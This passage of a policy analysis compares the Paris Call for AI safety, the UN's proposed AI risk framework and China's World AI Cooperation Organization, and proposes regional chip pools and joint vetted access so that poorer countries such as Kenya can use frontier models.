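Three wider initiatives also claim to address unequal access, and none of them contains a guarantee.

President Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to others, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

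The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the United States presumably chose not to sign. Stanciuc also reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but they make no promise about access. Developers commit to having ways of shutting their models down, which is sensible for safety but unwelcome to a state that depends on those models. The useful parts for outsiders are the plans for rapid alerts after serious incidents and for a public store of test results in a standard format, where a ministry with no testers of its own could look up how well a model hacks. But the signatories agreed to publish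 only "non-sensitive" findings, and less than a month later Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the most important security discovery of the year.

The United Nations favours a broader membership. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that two existing UN bodies should help: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and an international scientific panel that gives every government the same evidence, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation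 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

A UN process is the only one of the three that would give Kenya a formal say in the criteria. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the framework (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The Trump administration has shown more interest in voluntary arrangements. In September the president brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). A framework without the United States could still produce shared tests and warnings, but it could not stop another letter like Lutnick's.

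China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Stan reported that in June 2026 Beijing invited every country to join. On paper, the organization's membership rule is the most generous of any scheme because it has no test of trust. Members are supposed to get easier access to Chinese technology, though Chinese officials still decide on export licences.

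Beijing's draft export list is also clearer than anything Washington has published about models, because it sets the threshold for restrictions at two trillion weights. If relations with China soured, a member could keep any weights it had downloaded but could lose online services and future versions. China would gain influence over technical standards and a large group of countries whose software runs on Chinese models.

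### What poorer countries could use

Most of these designs favour countries with something to trade. The 18 allies exempted by the Diffusion Rule included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and a new list would probably look similar. Few poor countries could protect a closed model's weights to a developer's satisfaction. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that it will still depend on foreign platforms and hardware. Hosting the machines therefore won't by itself give Kenyans a right to use what runs on them.

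Warnings and patches are the most useful design for these countries because the countries don't have to be admitted to a tier to benefit. They also suit the threats that poorer countries face. In 2022 a ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government led the president to declare a national emergency, and the attackers did not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poorer country almost certainly gets more protection today from spending on basic security than from spending on training a model.

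The best proposal for running models came from the Bridgetown summit, where participants suggested shared regional pools of chips, paid for jointly by governments, companies and philanthropists, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The hardware to run Kimi K3 costs roughly $2–3 million, so ten countries could share one installation for $200,000–300,000 each, plus electricity and staff. It would serve only a modest number of users, but it would be enough for government translators and a few security teams. The summit only urged donors to invest more, so the pools still need funding.

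Countries in a region could also apply for vetted access together. One emergency response team could use Mythos to check the hospitals, ports and tax systems of a dozen countries, and Anthropic could vet it far more easily than a dozen separate teams. Anthropic's current terms make this awkward because a team needs a second approval to work for others. A standard approval for regional public bodies would fix that without giving anybody a permanent right to the model.

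Regional pools would create the same dependence on a smaller scale, since the country hosting the machines could cut off its neighbours in a dispute. Members can reduce that risk cheaply if each keeps its own copy of the weights and the host signs an agreement, before the pool opens, to give notice of any cutoff.
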